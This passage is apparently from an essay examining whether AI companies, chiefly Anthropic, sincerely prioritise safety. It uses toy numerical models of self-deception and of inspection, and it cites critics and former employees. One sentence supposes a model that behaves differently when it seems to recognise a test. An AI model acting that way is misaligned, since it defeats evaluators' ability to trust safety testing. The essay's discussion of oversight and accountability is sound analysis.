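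The bias can affect which sacrifices seem worthwhile. Suppose extra testing would cost a company 20 and a pause would cost it 100. An unbiased leader would value their safety benefits at 50 and 150, and choose both. A self-deceived leader values the testing correctly but, without noticing, halves the estimated benefit of anything that threatens the company's lead. The pause seems worth only 75, so this leader pays for the testing but refuses to pause. An observer who discovered the testing would correctly conclude that the leader accepts losses for safety, but might also expect a pause, which this leader would refuse.

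The size of the danger is so uncertain that estimates of it can easily be biased. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* describes a conversation with Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds about the chance that making superintelligence safe would require a pause of at least ten years. He and the author agreed that a 15 percent chance would be high enough to matter to their disagreement, but Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5 percent. The author suspects that Anthropic employees have biased reasons for thinking the risk is low, but admits that the opposing case was harder to make than expected. There is no agreed method for calculating the true figure, so outsiders can't show that 5 percent is a rationalization.

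*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how an employee can suppress doubts. Vendrov felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments and decided he needed to work harder and find better evidence. He also recalls a recruiter telling him that all the co-founders had pledged two-thirds of their equity to charity and asking whether he would do the same. He said yes, unsure whether the job offer depended on his answer. Vendrov reconstructed these conversations from memory more than three years later. If his account is accurate, some employees' pledges were partly a response to pressure. People who have given something up for a cause also have a reason to keep believing in it, so a sacrifice can strengthen a mistaken belief.

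One way to look for self-deception is to check how often a company's close decisions favor its business. If unbiased leaders would favor the business half the time, eight or more of ten independent decisions would go that way only about 5 percent of the time. Thompson argues along these lines informally when he remarks on how often Anthropic's safety policies turn out to be good for business. But the calculation needs a complete list of decisions, and a critic's list may leave out cases such as the safety filters that annoyed customers. Safety and profit also overlap without any self-deception, since customers dislike faulty products.

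A better check is for a company to write down in advance what evidence would make it stop, and to let an outsider decide whether that evidence has appeared. Liars would resist this because they would expect it to expose them. Self-deceived leaders might agree to it, and would later face a judgment they would not have reached themselves. Anthropic's original scaling policy specified the evidence in advance but left the company to judge whether it had appeared.

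### When does motive predict conduct?

Good principles do not guarantee good behavior. *Does moral philosophy work?* (Häggström, 2026) cites research by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who mostly found that becoming a professor of ethics does not seem to make people more ethical. Someone can study ethics without caring about it unusually deeply, so the finding is weak evidence about sincere people. It is still a reason not to predict a company's conduct from the quality of its essays about safety.

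A company's motive may matter less than whether anyone is checking. Suppose that, without an inspector, a sincere company would run an expensive safety test 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent. With an inspector present, they would run it 95 and 90 percent of the time. An observer who thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere should expect it to run the test half the time without an inspector. Evidence that raises the observer's confidence in its sincerity to 66 percent, as in the earlier estimate for Mythos, raises that expectation only to about 60 percent. Sending an inspector raises it to more than 92 percent, even if the observer learns nothing about motive.

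Rules and incentives predict a company's conduct better than its motives do when outsiders can specify what they want, check whether the company has done it, and impose a serious penalty if it has not. They also outlast the people in charge, whereas a founder's sincerity is a poor guide to what a company will do after the founder leaves, or when thousands of employees and shareholders want something else.

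Motive is more useful for predicting choices that nobody can monitor or that nobody foresaw. For example, an engineer might notice, the night before a launch, that a model behaves slightly differently when it seems to recognize a test. If no rule covers the case and the company could dismiss the result as noise without anyone finding out, a sincere leader is more likely to investigate. But motive predicts effort better than success. Mowshowitz thinks that caring about safety and running a company well may be enough if Anthropic's methods can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim if the problem is well beyond those methods.

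The strategy that CA23 attributes to Anthropic would end with a choice that depends heavily on motive. If one company alone controlled a superintelligent AI, courts, customers and regulators might be unable to restrain it. How its leaders wanted to use that power would then matter far more than their willingness to give up money.
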